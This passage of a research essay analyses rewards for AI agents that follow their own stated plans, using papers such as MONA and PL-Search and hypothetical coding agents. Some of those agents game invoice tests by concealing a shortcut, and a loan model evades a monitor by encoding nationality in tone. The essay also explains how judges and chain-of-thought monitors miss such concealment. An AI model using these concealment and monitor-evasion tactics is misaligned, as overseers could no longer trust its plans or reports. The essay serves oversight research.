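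The gain in accuracy doesn't show that PL-Search agents followed their plans more closely. The researchers had the overlap score S for every attempt and could have compared it between the two versions, though S measures only agreement between texts. The reward clearly failed in one experiment, where they trained the instruction-tuned version of the model directly. The model wrote plans in the right format but then produced generic reasoning unrelated to the sub-questions. The researchers explain that its outputs varied too little at the start for training to find attempts worth rewarding.

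To address this, they used supervised fine-tuning on 4,500 example runs from a small model that had already learned to plan. They kept only runs with the right format and a correct answer, and preferred those with more searches, more varied queries and fuller summaries. The filter did not check whether the reasoning matched the plan, so a run that ignored its sub-questions but reached the right answer could have become an example. Fine-tuning alone gave 32.6% accuracy on the questions that needed several lookups, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 37.0%. As in the experiments with worked solutions, reinforcement learning built on a habit the examples had already taught.

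Lu and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the adherence reward either. When they removed the first stage, they also removed the plans that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for it and gave the freed training time to the third stage. The lower scores could come from any of these changes. But they kept recording the adherence score after they stopped rewarding it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the one model whose curve they show, adherence rose markedly in the first stage, then stayed stable and rose slightly during the other two.

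In the third stage, the reward depended only on format and task success, yet the agent kept following plans as it had learned to do. This agrees with evidence from question answering that outcome rewards tend to preserve good habits better than they create them. But it only partly substitutes for the missing before-and-after study, because the agent had just been rewarded for adherence, the third stage lasted only one pass through the training data, and the plan changed after each action.

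DeepSeek-V3 wrote the first plans, judged adherence and success, and simulated the agent's environments, so a quirk in its judgement could affect all four. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 30 samples for each model and benchmark and found about 98% agreement, but they don't report agreement on adherence separately.

DecomposeR has the largest drop in the table. Without the execution reward, its scores fell on all three benchmarks, and the researchers report that the branch reports covered their key points "substantially" less. Lower coverage is expected because the reward measures coverage, and without a figure it is hard to say how large the effect was. Some of the full system's improvement also came from better plans, not only better adherence. When GPT-4.1 carried out the plans in place of the trained answerer, plans from DecomposeR's planner still scored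 2.3 to 3.9 points higher than plans from a version trained only on the quality of the final answer.

The clearest measurement in any of these papers comes from the last step of DecomposeR, which turns the branch reports into a final answer. With the full reward, 82% of the words in the branch reports reappeared in the final answer. Without the term that rewarded this reuse, the figure fell to 61%, and Hussain and colleagues conclude that the answerer was increasingly writing its final report from scratch. Benchmark scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.3 points, so two versions of the system with almost equally good results differed considerably in how much they used the work they had planned.

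## What a plan-adherence reward leaves open

DecomposeR's reuse term made the agent draw more on its earlier work, but such a reward does not necessarily favour honest plans over false ones. We can check this roughly with the four agents from the invoice example. A plans to trace the cause of the error and does so. B writes the same plan but takes a shortcut, matching the file of expected totals. C says it will take the shortcut and does, and D writes a vague plan and takes the shortcut. A passes the tests in half of its attempts, and the other three pass in 90% of theirs.

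### The four agents with an adherence reward

Suppose training adds a reward w whenever a judge finds no departure from the plan, and the judge catches a real departure with probability d. A and C do what they planned, and D's plan is too vague to break, so all three always earn w. B departs from its plan every time and earns w only when the judge misses the departure. In the last three columns of the table, a reviewer also reads each plan before the agent acts and rejects the plans of C and D, which ends the attempt with no reward.

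| Agent | Adherence reward only | With refusals | With refusals, w = 0.5, d = 0.9 | With refusals, w = 0.5, d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 + w | 0.5 + w | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.9 + w(1 − d) | 0.9 + w(1 − d) | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.9 + w | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 + w | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adherence reward alone breaks the tie between B and C, since C now earns w × d more than B. This helps the reader, who can tell from C's plan that it will take a shortcut. But A still earns 0.4 less than C and D, and raising w can't close that gap because all three earn the same adherence reward. C and D also remain tied, so training doesn't favor an announced shortcut over a vague plan.

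With refusals, only A and B still compete. A earns more when 0.5 + w is greater than 0.9 + w(1 − d), which simplifies to w × d > 0.4. If w is 0.5 and the judge catches nine departures in ten, the product is 0.45 and A earns 0.05 more, a difference that chance could easily hide in a small batch of attempts. If the judge catches only six in ten, the product is 0.3 and B earns more. Since d can't exceed 1, w has to be above 0.4 even with a perfect judge. The threshold is the shortcut's lead over honest work, so the reward has to be largest on the tasks that the agent finds hardest to do honestly.

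Refusing plans can also backfire when refusals count as failures in training. With w = 0.5 and d = 0.6, C earns 1.4 without refusals and B earns 1.1. Once the reviewer refuses C's plan, B earns the most of the four, so training moves the model from a shortcut it announces to one it conceals. Developers who can't reliably catch departures would learn more by letting C announce its shortcut and then repairing the task. A user who refuses a plan in ordinary work doesn't change the model unless developers later train on the session.

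### Plans that an agent can break

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises D's plan as too vague. A plan specific enough for an agent to violate would be as detailed as the ones Anthropic asks for in its lesson on plan mode. But specific plans give honest agents more chances to slip. At 90% reliability per step, A would follow all eight steps of a plan only 43% of the time. If one departure forfeits all of w and the judge catches 90% of departures, w has to exceed 1.03 for A to beat B, which makes following the plan worth more than passing the tests.

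Scoring each step separately, as PilotRL does, reduces the penalty for A, but also for B. In a four-step plan, B may inspect the code, write the test and run the full suite, and depart from the plan only at the correction. B then loses at most a quarter of w, so with d = 0.9, w must exceed 1.78 for honest work to earn more reward. When approving the plan, a reviewer could reduce this problem by marking the most important steps, so that departing from the plan at the correction loses more reward than skipping a rerun of the tests.

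The judge also has to see what the agent did. If it only compares texts, as PL-Search's formula does, d would be 0 for an agent that describes the planned step and then does something else, so no value of w would make A the better choice.

The scaffold's log is better evidence, provided the agent can't alter it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the documentation developers should have before continuing a reinforcement-learning run on their most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines include keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof form, for example in write-once storage. The purpose is to investigate incidents, but a log used to judge plan adherence would need the same protection.

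### Approval before the work starts

A reviewer who already knows that the tests passed may be tempted to accept a vague plan after the fact. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method at Google DeepMind around approval in advance. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards of all later steps. MONA trains each step only on

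reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but it learns to do so only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

An adherence reward normally reinforces the plan as well as the later actions that match it. Training therefore favours plans that are easy to match, whether or not they are good. One of the MONA experiments has a similar structure. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code, and the reward for the code depended on how many of those tests it passed. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered.

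With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same scores but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code that followed. The measured reward was lower, and the code did better on the thorough tests. These results come from ten runs of each method. An agent that writes a vague plan to make adherence easy is doing the same thing this model did when it wrote trivial tests.

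Developers could apply the same separation to plans by training the plan's words only on the reviewer's approval and the actions on test results and adherence. An agent would then gain nothing from writing a plan that was easy to follow. Training the planner first, as DecomposeR does, achieves a similar separation. None of the MONA experiments rewarded adherence, so they did not test this extension.

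Approval must not depend on the outcome, even indirectly. In another MONA experiment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Nationality determined the right answer in every training example, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the right answer only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. Under MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

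Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's estimate with a trial run. A fixed model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval score. The agent went back to encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries. Approving plans for the invoice bug by trying them out and keeping those that pass the tests would be the same mistake, because plans that lead to the shortcut pass more often.

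Approval doesn't remove the need to detect departures from the plan. MONA targets cheating that takes several steps to set up, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop an agent from cheating within one step. They give the example of a model that writes code to return the expected output for each known test, which is close to what B does after its plan is approved.

Reviewers can also be misled. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its action before approval can make cheating within a single step more likely. A plan is such an explanation, so training on approval may produce plans that are more persuasive but no more accurate. Reviewers also can't approve a good idea that looks bad to them. For example, human players first took a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where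 they would increase monitoring first. Their language-model tests had only two steps, and their longer test used a toy grid world. The grid-world test gives some reassurance that reviewers needn't be perfect, because the agent could still do the task without cheating when the approval scores contained a lot of random error, as long as it planned a suitable number of steps ahead.

### Revising the plan in the open

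An agent rewarded for following its plan may keep following a bad one. An incomplete repair plan did more harm than having no plan, and programs that forced agents to stick to their original steps usually helped only a little.

Suppose A opens the rounding function, finds it correct, and realises that the error must be elsewhere. If A finishes the original plan, it earns w and almost certainly fails the tests. If it tries to fix the real cause without updating the plan, it passes the tests with probability s and earns s + w(1 − d) on average. Leaving the plan therefore earns more only when s is greater than w × d. But w × d must exceed 0.4 to deter B from taking its shortcut, so any reward strong enough to deter B also gives an honest agent more for finishing a wrong plan when its chance of success elsewhere is 40% or less.

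The agent can avoid this conflict by revising its plan openly. If it writes the new plan before acting on it and the reviewer approves, the judge can measure adherence against the new version. The agent then earns s + w, at least as much as it would earn by finishing the bad plan. This requires another review, which takes little effort when a language model does it during training but more when an engineer has to stop other work to do it.

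Revisions need approval as well as a record. Otherwise, B could get its first plan approved and then, just before copying the expected totals, update the plan to name the file that contains them. The plan would disclose the shortcut, but nobody would be due to read it again. Requiring approval only for changes to the method, the files or anything hard to undo would catch the important revisions without stopping the agent for minor ones, such as reordering two tests.

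### Plans that fit a wrong action

Cai and colleagues left a consistency reward out of PACT because a model can remove a mismatch by changing its plan to fit a wrong action. This is a failure if the goal is to complete more tasks, since the model loses a correct plan and its action is still wrong. But for a reviewer, a plan that accurately describes a wrong edit is better than a correct plan followed by a wrong edit, because the reviewer can spot the error and refuse the edit.

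Ideally, an agent whose action departs from a correct plan would change the action and keep the plan. Separate rewards for the plan and the actions would push training in that direction. The adherence score would change only the probability of the actions given the plan, so the direct way to raise it would be to follow the plan more closely. The plan's wording would change only in response to the reviewer's approval. PilotRL's first stage partly does this, since another model supplies the plans. The separation can't be perfect in a single model, because the plan and the actions share the same weights.

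### What judges cost and get wrong

Judges also report departures that didn't happen. If f is the probability of a false alarm on an honest attempt, A earns 0.5 + w(1 − f), and honest work now earns the higher reward only if w × (d − f) > 0.4. A judge that is right 75% of the time on both honest and dishonest attempts has d − f = 0.5, so w has to exceed 0.8.

That accuracy is not unusually low. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, trained agents on whether their sequence of searches and calculations was complete enough to answer the question. This is a process reward, but it doesn't involve a stated plan. To check the reward, they labelled 925 attempts by hand and had a language model judge the same attempts. The model agreed with the labels on 74.6% of attempts when it judged the actions and 65.3% when it judged the final answers, which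 supports judging actions, at least for this kind of question.

But a judge can have high overall accuracy and a low d if most attempts are good and it accepts nearly all of them. Li, Hu and Wang also report an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted attempts that were good with the share of good attempts that the judge accepted. Together, the accuracy and F1 score imply that the judge correctly rejected only about 42 of the 925 attempts and made about 235 mistakes, assuming that F1 counts complete attempts as the positives. The model that supplied the rewards during training was much smaller than the judge in this check and may have made more mistakes. For an adherence reward, developers would need to report d and f separately, on attempts where they know whether the agent departed from its plan. People would also find some of these cases hard to judge, as the low agreement between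 the raters of the household-chore runs showed.

Reading every command of every attempt is expensive, and checking only a sample weakens the reward proportionally. If a perfect judge reads one attempt in ten, d falls to 0.1 and w has to exceed 4. An agent that followed its plan but failed the tests would then earn 4, while one that passed the tests but was caught departing from its plan would earn 1. Training would mostly teach agents to follow plans, and success would matter much less.

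A program that takes little compute can do part of the checking. It can detect whether the agent edited a file the plan didn't list, skipped the promised test run, or wrote the fix before the test, leaving a language model to judge only the remaining questions. This works best for plans specific enough to compare with a log.

### The agent that leaves out its reason

Even combined, these safeguards would miss the agent that proposed rounding down as normal accounting practice and never mentioned the file of expected totals. Its plan is specific, a reviewer might well approve it, and the agent follows it exactly. The agent earns 0.9 + w for any value of d, so it scores higher than A under every setting in the calculation.

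The agent's fault is that it didn't disclose its real reason, and an adherence score doesn't measure disclosure. The log might help because it records that the agent opened the file, but honest agents open files too. A reviewer who knows accounting might question the rounding rule, and better tests might include invoices that the file doesn't list. Otherwise, the agent's chain of thought may be the best evidence of its real reason, which raises the question of whether training should also reward what the model writes there.

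### Rewarding what the model writes

Penalising written text can change the text without changing the conduct it describes. OpenAI gives this as the main reason for its policy of not grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, an OpenAI post, warns that even rewarding well-behaved reasoning could lead a model to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model.

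The policy has been hard to keep. In the same post, OpenAI reports that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with that analysis. Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

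OpenAI found no clear damage, which is mildly encouraging, but these cases were accidents, and a deliberate reward would apply more pressure for longer. OpenAI still expects monitorability to degrade under enough pressure.

Others have rewarded the reasoning text directly and reported gains. Yu and colleagues raised both of their scores for the link between reasoning and answer without losing accuracy, and fine-tuning on examples that name a cue made a model much more open about it. The disagreement is partly about different rewards. A reward for reasoning that looks acceptable doesn't depend on what the model then does, but a reward for reasoning that matches or predicts the model's behaviour can fall when the text is false, if the judge can check it. The dispute is then largely about how often the judge can check, which it mostly can't do for the rounding plan.

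Rewarding honest text may also fail to produce it. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still encoded nationality in the summary without mentioning it. They attribute this to the model's habits before training, an explanation also given for the earlier loan-officer experiment.

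Another option is to keep the reward and change how training uses it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which introduced the CoT Gradient method, also tests a method that stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while training computes the update. Neither method uses a judge to assess the text, so the model has no judge to mislead. In one test task, which resembles B's behaviour, a model has to repair faulty code and can pass the visible tests with a hard-coded table of answers while its reasoning describes an ordinary search for the bug. The paper reports that its methods made such cheating more visible in the reasoning.

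Applying this to agents would take care. A model answering a question can reasonably rely on its reasoning alone, but a coding agent has to respond to each new test result. If it could see only its plan, it would keep following that plan even after test results showed it was wrong, which is what open revision is meant to prevent.

### A published plan and private reasoning

One compromise is to apply the reward to the plan but not to the chain of thought. The plan would have to be a document separate from the chain of thought, like the one an engineer approves in plan mode. The reviewer would read the plan, the adherence judge would read the plan and the log, and neither would see the chain of thought.

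The reasoning could then serve as a second source of evidence. Korbak and colleagues argue that training shapes a chain of thought less directly than it shapes outputs, so the chain of thought may contain information that the model is rewarded for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. The agent that proposed rounding down might write in its private reasoning that this reproduces the totals in the file. A monitor that compared the reasoning with the stated plan could stop the agent before it edited anything. Developers could use the monitor's findings to stop runs and investigate tasks, but they would have to keep those findings out of the reward for the reasoning to remain useful evidence.

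Hiding the reasoning from the judges may not protect it completely, because training that makes outputs look good can also change the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour. It also describes a second mechanism, in which safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so that training reinforces both. A reward for plans that win approval could affect reasoning in the same two ways. An agent might learn to reason privately in the terms it expects the reviewer to accept, because such reasoning more often leads to an acceptable plan. The paper offers a remedy for each mechanism, so developers could reduce the effect.

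Private reasoning may also become less informative for other reasons. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study from November 2026, looked at how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. Earlier OpenAI results had suggested that reinforcement learning reduces control. The study describes both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If so, monitoring will have to rely more on the plan and the log, even though neither would have exposed the real reason for rounding down.

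Developers could test the compromise by planting a shortcut in some training tasks and training copies of one agent with and without the reward for its published plan. They would then count how often the private reasoning mentioned the shortcut in attempts where the agent used it but left it out of the plan. If the reasoning mentioned it less often in the copies trained with the plan reward, the reward would be affecting the reasoning too. They would also have to count how often each copy used the shortcut overall, because a plan reward that made shortcuts rarer might be worth some loss of openness about those that remained.
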